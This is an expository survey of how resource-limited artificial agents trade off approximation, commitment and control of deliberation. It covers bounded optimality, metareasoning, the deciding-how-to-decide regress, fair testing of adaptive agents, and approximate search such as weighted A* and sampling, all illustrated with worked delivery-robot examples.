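# How artificial agents cope with limited computation: approximation, commitment and control of deliberation

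## Why an agent with limits cannot simply choose the best action

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that books travel through a browser. Deliberation is the computation an agent performs to choose what to do, and it uses time, memory and energy. Since the 1950s, researchers in economics, statistics, philosophy and artificial intelligence have asked how an agent should choose when finding the best action would take more deliberation than it can perform. Three strategies recur in their answers. An agent can approximate, either by calculating less exactly or by simplifying the problem. It can commit to a plan, so that it has fewer decisions left to make. It can also control its deliberation by deciding how much to think and about what.

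### The expected-utility rule

The usual account of the best action comes from decision theory. The agent lists the choices open to it and the outcomes each choice might have. It gives every outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and a probability. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, write the expected utility of a choice c as

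EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o. P(o | c) is the probability of o given that the agent makes choice c, and U(o) is the utility of o. On this account, a rational agent makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across an office building and loses one unit of utility for every second a delivery takes. The route through the lobby always takes 300 seconds. A back corridor takes 180 seconds if its door is open and 540 if it is closed, because the robot cannot open doors and would have to turn round. If the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the door is open, the corridor takes 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 540 = 252 seconds on average, so a robot following the rule takes the corridor.

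The rule of maximising expected utility owes much of its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states it, the theorem places three conditions on an agent's preferences. First, the agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in a circle. Second, if it prefers gamble A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Third, mixing the same extra gamble into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. An agent that meets these conditions ranks gambles as if it were computing expected utilities. The theorem constrains what the agent prefers but leaves open how the agent could work out which option is best. Schut and Wooldridge stress this gap. They write that decision theory has served well for analysing decisions on paper,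 but that its founders never meant anyone to run it as a program, and that an agent that tried would seem to need unlimited time and computing power.

### Too many plans

The robot above had two routes to compare. Plans made of many steps are far more numerous, because the options multiply at every step. With 10 possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are 10^12 different sequences. A computer that evaluated a million sequences a second would need eleven and a half days to get through them. A thirteenth step would raise that to nearly four months, and a computer ten times as fast could plan only one step further in the same time. This assumes that each action has a single known result. If actions can turn out in several ways, the count grows faster still.

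Chess is the traditional example. Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, pointed out in 1957 that analyzing the game exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a chess program that is certain to find the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Keeping beliefs consistent is also impractical, because the number of cases to check grows so quickly. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that 140 independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10^42 cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, which must be a mistake, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2^140, the number of ways to mark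 each belief true or false.

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve, because a clever algorithm need not list them all. Route-finding software finds the shortest path through a city without enumerating every path. The best way onward from a junction is the same however the car got there, so the program works it out only once. Such shortcuts may not exist for the problems that agents actually face. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), which dates from 1987, discusses probabilistic reasoning in medicine, where a program uses a network of variables such as diseases and symptoms, with links showing which depend on which. When more than one path can link two variables, as is often the case in medical problems, computing exact probabilities is NP-hard. This means that every known method has a running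 time that grows explosively with the size of the network in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Particular networks may still be easy, but Horvitz saw little hope of special methods for some important classes of problem.

### A world that moves during the calculation

Even if an agent's method for choosing an action finishes, the agent acts later than it would have without deliberating. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish perfect rationality from calculative rationality. A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, while a calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Calculatively rational programs exist, but no agent is perfectly rational outside trivial environments, because the computation needed to select an action takes time.

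The time cost of deliberation is the utility an agent loses because it acts later. Horvitz proposed to count it openly. He split the net value of a computation into an object-related part, which is what the agent gains by knowing more about its problem, and an inference-related part, which is what the computing itself costs, chiefly through delay. The two can interact, but in the simplest case one just adds them up. For the delivery robot, suppose three kinds of search are available, and the robot stands still while it searches:

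| Search | Time spent searching | Average travel time on the route found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 1 s | 300 s | 301 s |
| Short search | 10 s | 252 s | 262 s |
| Exhaustive search | 90 s | 240 s | 330 s |

With the exhaustive search, the robot finds the best route but delivers the parcel last. Even the rough estimate gets the parcel there 29 seconds sooner. Horvitz's central point is that when delay makes the outcome worse, an approximation can have a higher expected value than the complete analysis, even though its answer is probably not the best one. The ranking depends on how much delay matters. If the robot plans overnight while it charges, delay does no harm and the exhaustive search is the better choice.

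An answer can also become outdated while the agent computes it. An environment is usually called static if it cannot change while the agent deliberates, and dynamic if it can. Dynamic environments vary in their dynamism, which is how fast they change relative to the agent. If doors in the building open and close about once an hour, a route that took 90 seconds to compute will usually still be passable. If they do so every minute, the robot may set off on a route that has already closed. The same building is less dynamic for a robot that can replan in one second.

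Thinking can use up an agent's limited time even when its environment stays the same. In chess with a clock, the position does not change while the player thinks, but each minute used leaves one fewer for later moves. Underwater, the environment can also change during planning. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle in a strong current. If it pauses to plan, the water carries it somewhere else, and the resulting plan may start from a place it has left. The paper adds that mobile robots in general use the same battery for planning and moving.

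### Missing facts and missing computation

An agent can fail to know the best action because it lacks facts or because it has not worked out what its facts imply. Decision theory handles missing facts well. If the robot does not know whether the corridor door is open, it assigns a probability and uses that to choose an action. As Russell and Subramanian note, the expectation in the formula is taken over the agent's own beliefs, so perfect rationality does not require knowing everything about the world.

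The theory does require omniscience about logic and mathematics. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard example in 1967, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes every digit, so no observation is missing and the theory requires the bettor to know the answer already. To comply, the bettor would have to compute the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but could not prove it.

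A lack of information and a lack of computation also need different remedies. MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, could not decide until a laboratory culture had positively identified an infection, which could take 48 hours. Doctors often had to treat patients sooner, based on early signs. A faster processor would not have shortened the wait, because the bacteria needed time to grow. In the example of the digit of π, only computation helps.

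An agent can often reduce the computation it needs by observing more before it plans. A robot that plans in advance for ten doors, each of which may be open or closed, faces 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Each door it checks before planning halves that number. Budd and colleagues use a similar case to argue for putting off detailed planning, because it is easier to see whether a door is open than to prepare a plan that covers both possibilities.

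### Simon and Good

In 1955 Simon proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" of economic theory with behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity of real organisms. In 1957 he gave the subject its name, bounded rationality. His best-known proposal was satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer stops searching when it finds an option that reaches a preset threshold, called its aspiration level. A robot that accepts any route with an expected time under 280 seconds takes the corridor as soon as it finds it, and so misses a 240-second route.

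The British statistician I. J. Good kept the goal of maximising expected utility but took the time and effort of deliberation into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed in *Rational Decisions* (Good 1992), a reprint of a paper from a lecture he gave in September 1951, that the rules of rational behaviour themselves take time and effort to apply. He later drew a distinction that the field still uses. Type I rationality means maximising expected utility while ignoring the time and effort spent deliberating. *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good 1971), a half-joking letter to a statistics journal, defined type II rationality as the recommendation to "maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing", and traced it to an article he had written for managers in 1962. In the table above, the type I choice is the 240-second route and the type II choice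 is the ten-second search.

Simon and Good agreed more than their slogans suggest. In their early work, both kept expected utility as the ideal, and by 1976 Simon was describing the overall problem as finding the best decision, taking into account the computation needed to reach it, which is almost Good's wording. Simon's satisficing gives a designer a procedure that is easy to program, though it needs a sensible threshold, whereas Good's Type II rationality specifies the goal but not the procedure.

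### Reasoning about reasoning

Good's definition adds a decision about deliberation to the decision about action, and the literature puts the two on separate levels. The object level is reasoning about the world, for example about which opening move to play in chess. The meta level, called metareasoning, is reasoning about which reasoning to perform, for example about whether the opening move deserves any thought. *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, describes the control side of metareasoning as deciding what reasoning to do and how much, as opposed to what actions to take.

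An early example is TEIRESIAS, a program built on top of MYCIN that rated the rules MYCIN could apply and chose which to run next. It compared the rules' values but had no description of what running a rule would lead to. Budd and colleagues' controller instead chooses at each step whether to run the robot's planner for another fixed interval or have the robot carry out the next action of its current plan.

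Choosing the best deliberation is also a decision problem that takes computation, which gives Savage's suspicion a practical form. Russell and Subramanian object to type II rationality because, if "maximise" means comparing every possible course of deliberation for a given decision, the meta-level problem is often harder than the object-level problem it was meant to make easier. They judge the fairly simple meta-level procedure that Good suggested for chess to be nearly practical but far from optimal. They propose looking for the best program the hardware can run, a standard they call bounded optimality, instead of the best deliberation for each separate decision.

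The objection rules out perfect metareasoning, but imperfect metareasoning is still useful if it saves more computation than it uses. Budd and colleagues meet this condition by training their controller beforehand, so that consulting it during a task takes little computation. Many designers simply fix the planning time in advance, based on what they know about the agent and the problems it is likely to face.

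### Three strategies for one robot

The delivery robot can use each strategy on an ordinary trip. To approximate, it estimates each route's travel time from its length on the floor plan, ignoring doors, lifts and people. This takes a second, but the robot then goes through the lobby even though the corridor is quicker on average, and it loses 39 seconds compared with the short search in the table.

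Commitment means continuing with an adopted plan without weighing it against every alternative. If a robot's chosen route passes 12 junctions, stopping at each one for a fresh ten-second search would add two minutes to the trip. A committed robot avoids this delay, but it drives past any shortcut that has opened since it left. If such a shortcut turns up on one trip in five and would save a minute, commitment loses an average of 12 seconds a trip, a tenth of the time the searches would take. In a building where shortcuts opened at every other junction, searching could easily save more time than it took.

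The robot controls its deliberation by deciding whether each search is worth the time it takes. At the start, when it has found only the lobby route, a ten-second search shortens the journey by 48 seconds on average, so the robot should search. Near the destination, a search could save perhaps 8 seconds, less than the time it takes, so the robot should keep moving. To make this comparison, it must estimate the saving before it searches, and a poor estimate leads it to search too often or too rarely.

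Approximation reduces the computation needed to make a decision, but the decision is worse. Commitment reduces how often the agent has to decide, at the risk that an earlier decision no longer suits the situation. Control of deliberation sets how much computation each decision receives, and setting that amount itself takes computation.

Working agents combine approximation, commitment and control of deliberation, partly because each can reduce the computation another needs. A robot usually has only enough computation to spare for a rough estimate of what more search would gain, and once it has committed to a route, it has to consult that estimate only when something unexpected happens. Budd and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a radioactive site, where every second in a contaminated area adds to its exposure. Its planner keeps improving a plan and can supply the best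 one so far at any moment. The robot stops to plan where radiation is low, for longer than it would elsewhere, and then drives through the hazardous stretch without pausing to improve its plan.

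## Setting the standard an agent is judged by

A designer can build many different agents by combining approximation, commitment and control of deliberation, and needs a way to tell which does best. The quality of single decisions is a poor guide. Suppose two programs sort parcels at a depot on identical computers. The fast program takes 1 second to choose a bin for a parcel and scores 0.8 points on average, while the careful program takes 2 seconds and scores 0.95. If a parcel is always waiting, the fast program sorts 60 a minute and scores 48 points, while the careful program sorts 30 and scores 28.5. If a parcel arrives only every 3 seconds, each program sorts all 20 that arrive in a minute, and the careful program scores 19 points to the fast program's 16.

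The two programs score equally when parcels arrive about 1.7 seconds apart. Changing the computer can also reverse the result. On a computer half as fast, the fast program takes 2 seconds per parcel and the careful one takes 4. If a parcel arrives every 3 seconds, the careful program handles only 15 a minute and earns 14.25 points, while the fast program still earns 16. Which program is better therefore depends on both the computer and the environment.

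### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality starts with an environment that is in some state at each tick of a clock. At every tick the agent receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors register, and performs an action, which helps to determine the next state. An agent function specifies the agent's behaviour completely by giving the action to perform now for every possible sequence of percepts so far. Doing nothing counts as an action, so an agent that thinks for ten ticks before it moves has a different agent function from one that makes the same move at once.

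The machine, M, runs a program, l, and can execute only a limited number of instructions per tick. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of a tick, M does nothing or repeats its last action. Running l on M thus produces one particular agent function. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible if some program on M produces it. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which sets no limit on how long a program takes to produce an answer.

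The designer supplies a utility function, U, that scores the whole history of the environment, so delay lowers the score whenever it makes the history worse. The program itself need not contain U. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, each possible environment E counts in proportion to its probability p(E):

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that l, running on M, produces in E)

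A bounded-optimal program is one for which V(l, M) is at least as high as for any other program that M can run.

A perfectly rational agent would have the best of all agent functions, whether or not any program could produce it. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, always exists. Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that a machine with finite memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. But even a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for 2^(2^26) different programs, a number about 20 million digits long, and nobody knows which of them plays best.

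### The mail sorter

For a narrow class of tasks, Russell and Subramanian could find a program and prove that it was the best. Their example is a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. It scores 1 for the right bin, 0 for a wrong bin, and at least 0 for rejecting a letter. The machine has a set of neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

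If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the machine should run only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the machine should also run only one network, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting c times its running time.

When the next letter's arrival time is uncertain, running several networks in a row can be better than running one. Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, and a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter comes after either 2 or 6 seconds, with equal probability, and having no answer scores 0. The quick network alone scores 0.6. The slow network alone scores 0.45, because half the time it has not finished. Running the quick network and then the slow one scores 0.75, because the machine has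 the quick answer by 2 seconds and the slow one by 6.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose steeply with running time at first and then levelled off. They compared the best sequence of networks with three policies that each ran a single network:

- the best single network for the given arrival rate;
- a network with a 50 per cent chance of finishing before the next letter;
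- a network with a 90 per cent chance of finishing before the next letter.

The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7 per cent more on the same hardware. The 50 per cent policy did about as well as the best single network when the average gap between letters was 2 seconds or less, but far worse when it was above 5 seconds. The 90 per cent policy did poorly when the average gap was 3 seconds or less, but caught up once it exceeded 4 seconds. In a separate test with an average gap of 20 seconds, the sequence's lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became more irregular.

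The proof covers only programs that are lists of networks, so a different kind of program might do better on the same chip. It also assumes that the designer knows how often letters arrive and how fast and accurate each network is. Russell and Subramanian partly relax this assumption by letting the machine learn its networks from examples. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best one by no more than the error in the learned networks plus twice the error in their estimated accuracy.

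### Allowing for a faster machine

Under strict bounded optimality, a slight change to the machine can change which program is best. The theory of ordinary algorithms avoids this problem by ignoring constant factors. It counts a method as an advance if its running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem, but not if it just replaces one instruction with a slightly quicker one. Results can therefore carry over from one machine to another, and researchers can use one result as a component of the next.

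Russell and Subramanian introduce a similar slack for agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some number k such that l, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any program on the original machine. In the worst-case version, this has to hold for all environments above some level of complexity n₀:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

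Here kM is the faster machine, and V* is the lowest value that a program gets in any environment of complexity n. An average-case version uses expected value and drops the condition on n. If the two depot programs were the only ones available and a parcel arrived every 3 seconds, the fast program would fail this average-case test, because it would earn 16 points a minute however fast its computer was, while the careful program earns 19 on the original machine. With an endless queue, both would pass, but the careful program would need a computer about 1.7 times as fast.

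The looser standard also allows one program to handle every kind of time pressure. This universal program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. For any deadline of t seconds, one stage lasts at least t but less than 2t seconds. That stage and all the earlier ones take less than 4t seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them by the deadline. The designer no longer has to know the deadline in advance, but the program still needs a signal to stop.

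A factor of four in machine speed makes no difference to the theorem, but it could be impractical in a battery-powered robot. A program that needs a machine a million times as fast also satisfies the definition, which is why Russell and Subramanian say they would be content with a program that satisfies it unless k, the required speedup, were enormous.

### Putting a price on information

Bounded optimality requires a description of the machine, which a designer may not have. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) proposes a different standard, which penalizes an agent for the information it processes when making a decision. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea and represents all the agent's limits with a single number.

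The agent starts with a prior, Q(x), which is the probability that it would choose option x without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x). The agent should choose the P that maximises

F[P] = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far deliberation has moved the agent's choice probabilities away from its prior. The number α sets the price of that movement, and a small α makes it expensive. The solution is

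P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) e^(αU(x))

Each option's probability is its prior probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 0, the agent chooses according to its prior. As α grows without limit, the agent always picks the best option, as the expected-utility rule requires.

Suppose the delivery robot is initially equally likely to take the lobby route, which takes 300 seconds, or the corridor, which takes 252 seconds on average. If α is 0.02 per second, the corridor becomes e^(0.02 × 48), or about 2.6, times as likely as the lobby, so the robot takes it 72 per cent of the time. The average journey falls from 276 to 265 seconds. In the formula, the information counts as about 5 extra seconds of travel. If α is 0.1, the robot takes the corridor 99 per cent of the time.

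An agent can follow this rule without examining every option. It draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available, which the agent must know in advance. If it rejects the option, it draws again. This is a randomised form of Simon's satisficing. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that the number the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α. Adding options does not lengthen the search if the proportion of good ones stays the same.

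The information cost is an imperfect substitute for time. Ortega and colleagues derive it by modelling deliberation as repeated random draws until one hits a target, which makes it proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 therefore adds the same amount to the information cost as going from 10 to 100, but takes ten times as long on a computer that inspects options one at a time. For a robot that loses utility every second, the formula would understate the loss from a long search, although inspecting options in parallel would narrow the gap. The formula is useful for describing how a limited agent's choices spread over its options, but a designer choosing between two programs for a particular chip would learn more by running both and comparing their total scores.

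### Three computational approaches

Shlomo Zilberstein's *Metareasoning and Bounded Rationality* (2008) sorts computational approaches to bounded rationality into three classes: approximate reasoning, optimal metareasoning and bounded optimality. Each suggests a different measure. With approximate reasoning, the designer can measure how close the answers come to those of an exact method. The goal of optimal metareasoning is Good's type II rationality, so the measure is the utility of each decision minus the utility lost by taking time to reach it. With bounded optimality, the measure is the value of the whole program, including any metareasoning it contains.

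A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a route planner might stop searching at the right moment on every trip and still perform worse than one that always searches for ten seconds, if the second has a better search method.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

Optimal metareasoning faces an old objection, which is that deciding how to decide also takes time. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with someone choosing how much to save for retirement. Before settling on a sum, the saver can choose a method for working it out. Before choosing a method, the saver can consider how to choose between methods. The argument can be set out as follows:

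1. Finding the best action costs computation, and a rational agent takes that cost into account.
2. To do so, the agent must choose among ways of deliberating.
3. Making that choice well also costs computation.
4. The reason for counting the cost of choosing an action applies equally to the cost of choosing how to deliberate. The agent must therefore choose among ways of making that choice as well, and so on without end.
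5. A choice is rational only if the agent has rationally made every higher choice on which it depends.
6. A finite agent cannot complete an endless series of choices, so it can never choose rationally once it counts the cost of thinking.

Ortega and colleagues make the same point algebraically. An agent that cannot maximise U could try to maximise U − C, where C is the cost of deliberating. But U − C is another utility function, and maximising it has its own cost. They conclude that agents may use metareasoning but that it cannot define bounded rationality. The regress would be harmless if each level took a tenth as long as the one below, because ten seconds of search would then lead to less than 11.2 seconds of computation in total. But no computer can execute ever shorter steps.

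In daily life, people do at some point stop deliberating about how to decide. The philosopher Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

### Testing the replies

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies that the endless series is a problem for whoever models the agent, not for the agent itself. In his example, someone can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. A full model has to include the option of testing the number, the option of looking for a better test, and so on. Lipman proves that if the modeller keeps adding such options, the list eventually stops changing, though the additions may have to continue beyond an ordinary infinite sequence. The agent then takes whichever option on the final list seems best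 to it. This answers the charge that economists contradict themselves when they explain imperfect choices by optimal decision procedures. Thorstad objects that such an elaborate decision problem has little to do with the ones limited agents face. The model also doesn't give programmers a procedure they could implement.

Another reply is to settle the meta-level policy at design time. The designer works out how long the agent should search in each kind of situation, and the agent looks up the answer. If an hour of computing at design time saves half a second per decision, the agent recovers that hour after 7,200 decisions. The saving depends on the agent meeting the conditions the designer planned for. If the depot's designer chose the careful program for quiet conditions and the queue then became endless, the depot would score 19.5 points a minute less than with the fast program. The designer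 also has to decide how long to spend improving the policy, so the same regress arises at design time. It is less serious there because the design time is spread over thousands of decisions, but that does not explain why stopping is rational.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging programs instead of single decisions. A program's value depends on what happens when it runs, whether or not anyone chose it rationally. If the program spends a second deciding how long to search, its score already reflects that second, so there is no further level of deliberation to account for.

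Thorstad sets three requirements for a solution to the regress. It should identify the decision problem that a limited agent faces, show that this problem typically has a rational solution, and explain how a limited agent could face it. Bounded optimality meets the first two if the problem is to choose a program for a given machine. It does badly on the third, because neither a robot nor its designer can search through 2^(2^26) programs. A designer can use it to rank the programs at hand, but still has to decide when to stop looking for a better one.

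Judging an agent by its program can also lead people to excuse bad decisions. Thorstad argues against the view, held by Simon and many other theorists, that an action is rational if it results from suitable deliberation. The argument uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so they may have been sensible not to check this one, but the answer is still irrational. Likewise, the best mail-sorting program will send some letters to the wrong bin. Its high average score justifies running it but doesn't make those decisions correct.

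Thorstad would judge actions, deliberation and metareasoning separately, each by whether it was the best available. He thinks limited agents may face only the first few levels, and that at a higher level the rational choice may be not to deliberate at all. An agent can therefore act rationally without having made a rational choice at every level above. This explains well why stopping can be rational, but a designer choosing between a robot that deliberates better and one that acts better still needs a total score.

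Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and accepting an option that is good enough. Thorstad points out that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and a search order, and choosing those can take deliberation too.

### What a fair test must charge for

A fair test scores each program over a whole run, including the decisions it makes late or misses. Both levels of reasoning must run on the same machine and use the same clock and battery. The test should report computation done beforehand, such as training a controller, as a separate entry, along with the number of decisions the designer expects to spread it over. The test tasks should differ from those used to tune the programs and cover a range of conditions, since which depot program does better depends on the arrival rate. Some conditions offer more points than others, so it helps to divide the score by the points available,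 as researchers do in Tileworld, a simulated world of changing tasks.

Meta-level overhead is easy to leave out of a test, and omitting it can change the result. Suppose the depot has an endless queue half the time and a parcel arriving every 3 seconds the other half. The fast program averages 32 points a minute and the careful one 23.75. A third program checks the queue before each parcel, then uses the fast method if more parcels are waiting and the careful method if not. If checking took no time, it would average 33.5 points. If each check takes 0.1 seconds, it sorts fewer than 55 parcels a minute when the depot is busy, and its average drops to 31.3. Leaving out the checking time would make the third program look 5 per cent better than the fast one, when it is actually 2 per cent worse. It beats the fast program only if a check takes less than about 0.07 seconds.

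The choice of baseline also matters. Even with 0.1-second checks, the third program scores 32 per cent more than the careful program, which would look impressive if the fast program were left out of the test. An adaptive agent should therefore be compared with the best fixed policy, one that deliberates the same way every time and has been tuned as thoroughly as the agent. In the mail-sorting simulation, this baseline is the best single network. The 50 and 90 per cent policies would have been misleading baselines because each did badly at some arrival rates.

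It also helps to compare the adaptive agent with two simpler fixed policies, one that acts on the first answer available and one that deliberates until the deadline. If either does as well as the adaptive agent, there was little to gain on those tasks from varying the amount of deliberation. For example, in a depot where the queue was always endless, the program that checks would choose the fast method every time and fall behind the fast program by exactly the time it spent checking.

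## Approximating the calculation

An agent that lacks the time or computing power for an exact calculation can solve the same problem approximately. How far it can rely on the answer depends on what the method guarantees. Some methods guarantee an answer within a set factor of the best one, so a robot might know that its route takes at most 20 per cent longer than the quickest. Others guarantee accuracy with high probability, such as an estimate of average travel time that is within 10 seconds of the true value in 95 cases out of 100. The weakest guarantee is that the answer converges to the correct one as the computation continues indefinitely, with no bound on the error after any particular number of steps.

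### Routes within a fixed factor of the best

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost path through a map or the lowest-cost sequence of actions. It keeps an open list of places it has reached but not yet searched beyond. For each place n, it computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost, called a heuristic. It then expands the place with the lowest f by adding that place's neighbours to the list. If h is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns an optimal path. For a robot minimising travel time, the straight-line distance divided by its top speed is an admissible heuristic.

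Weighted A*, which dates from 1970, multiplies the heuristic by a weight W greater than 1 and expands the place with the lowest g(n) + W × h(n). This favours places that seem close to the goal, so the search often expands far fewer places than A* does. If h is admissible, the g value of the path it finds is at most W times the lowest possible.

Suppose a robot can reach an office through junction A or junction B, and W is 1.5. All times are in seconds.

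| Junction | Time from start | Estimated time left | True time left | g + h | g + 1.5h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 200 | 210 | 240 | 340 |
| B | 120 | 135 | 150 | 255 | 322.5 |

A* expands A first and returns the 250-second route. Weighted A* expands B first and finds a route of 270 seconds. Since 270 is lower than A's weighted value of 340, it returns that route without expanding A.

Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, set out the proof of the bound. Until the search ends, the open list always contains some place n that lies on an optimal path and that the search has reached in the cheapest way. In the example, this is A. At the goal h is 0, so the search returns a path of cost C only when C is the lowest weighted value on the list. If h*(n) is the true remaining cost and C* is the cost of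 an optimal path, then

C ≤ g(n) + W h(n) ≤ g(n) + W h*(n) ≤ W (g(n) + h*(n)) = W C*

The first inequality holds because the search chose the goal over n, the second because h never overestimates, and the third because W is greater than 1. In the example, the values are 270 ≤ 340 ≤ 355 ≤ 375.

Each inequality adds slack, so the answer is usually much better than the bound. Holte and colleagues ran weighted A* on 568 problems from planning competitions, with six heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. With five of the heuristics, at least half the answers were optimal at every weight, and three-quarters were within 15 per cent of the optimum. These figures may overstate how well the method performs, because they cover only the problems that every combination of weight and heuristic solved within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. On 400 puzzles and vehicle-routing problems, most answers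 were suboptimal at weights of 2 or more, although the worst errors were smaller than on the planning problems.

A higher weight does not always make the search faster. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, compared A* and weighted A* with greedy search, which ignores g and follows the heuristic alone. In one puzzle and one simulated road network, greedy search expanded more places than A* did. The heuristic's average error was a poor predictor of when greedy search would be slow. In a sliding-tile puzzle where every move cost the same, the heuristic was off by 33 per cent on average and greedy search was fast. When different tiles cost different amounts to move, the error was 29 per cent but greedy search was slow. The heuristic's correlation with the number of steps left to the goal was a better predictor. It was 0.71 in the puzzle with equal costs and 0.37 in the other.

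The bound also depends on conditions that modern systems may not meet. A neural network trained to estimate remaining costs can overestimate them, which breaks the second inequality in the proof. To counter this, *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) subtracts the same safety margin from every prediction. Tests can show that a margin has been large enough so far, but not that it will be on the next problem. The first inequality relies on expanding places in strict order, which a search running on several processors does not do. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014) explains that a parallel version must explore or rule out every remaining place before its answer is guaranteed.

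Focal search can use any rule to choose which place to expand next, provided that the place's f is at most w × f_min, where f_min is the lowest f on the open list and w is the allowed factor. If h is admissible, f_min is a lower bound on the cost of any path to the goal, so the solution costs at most w times the minimum. However, f_min may stay the same for thousands of steps, which keeps useful places just outside the limit. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues, 2026) therefore expands the place with the lowest f on a random 30 per cent of steps, to raise f_min. In tests on the 15-puzzle, this increased the share of runs that found a solution from 44.3 to 83.6 per cent. In a pancake-sorting puzzle, where the useful places were usually eligible already, the probabilistic version expanded about 35 per cent more places than ordinary focal search on the problems that both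 solved.

### Choosing from a few samples

Many calculations are averages over things the agent does not know, such as which doors are open. The agent can estimate such an average by simulating some cases at random and averaging those, instead of adding up every case. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 independent samples are enough to estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however many possible cases there are. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes 1,060 samples, and halving the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,952.

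An agent that only has to choose between two options needs far fewer. Suppose each independent sample favours the better option with probability 0.7, and the agent takes the option that wins most of its samples. With three samples, it chooses correctly if all three favour the better option or exactly two do, which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If a correct choice is worth 1 and each sample costs 0.03, three samples are best:

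| Samples | Chance of choosing the better option | Cost of samples | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.03 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.09 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.15 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.21 | 0.664 |

The table assumes that the better option always gives the better result. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) studied choices in which even a perfect reasoner is sometimes wrong. Suppose the corridor is the faster route on 70 per cent of trips. A robot that deliberated for ever would always take the corridor and be right 70 per cent of the time. If it imagines one possible trip and takes whichever route is faster on that trip, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. Three samples raise this to 61.4 per cent and five to 63.5 per cent. With 0.03 deducted for each sample, these gains are too small to justify taking more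 than one.

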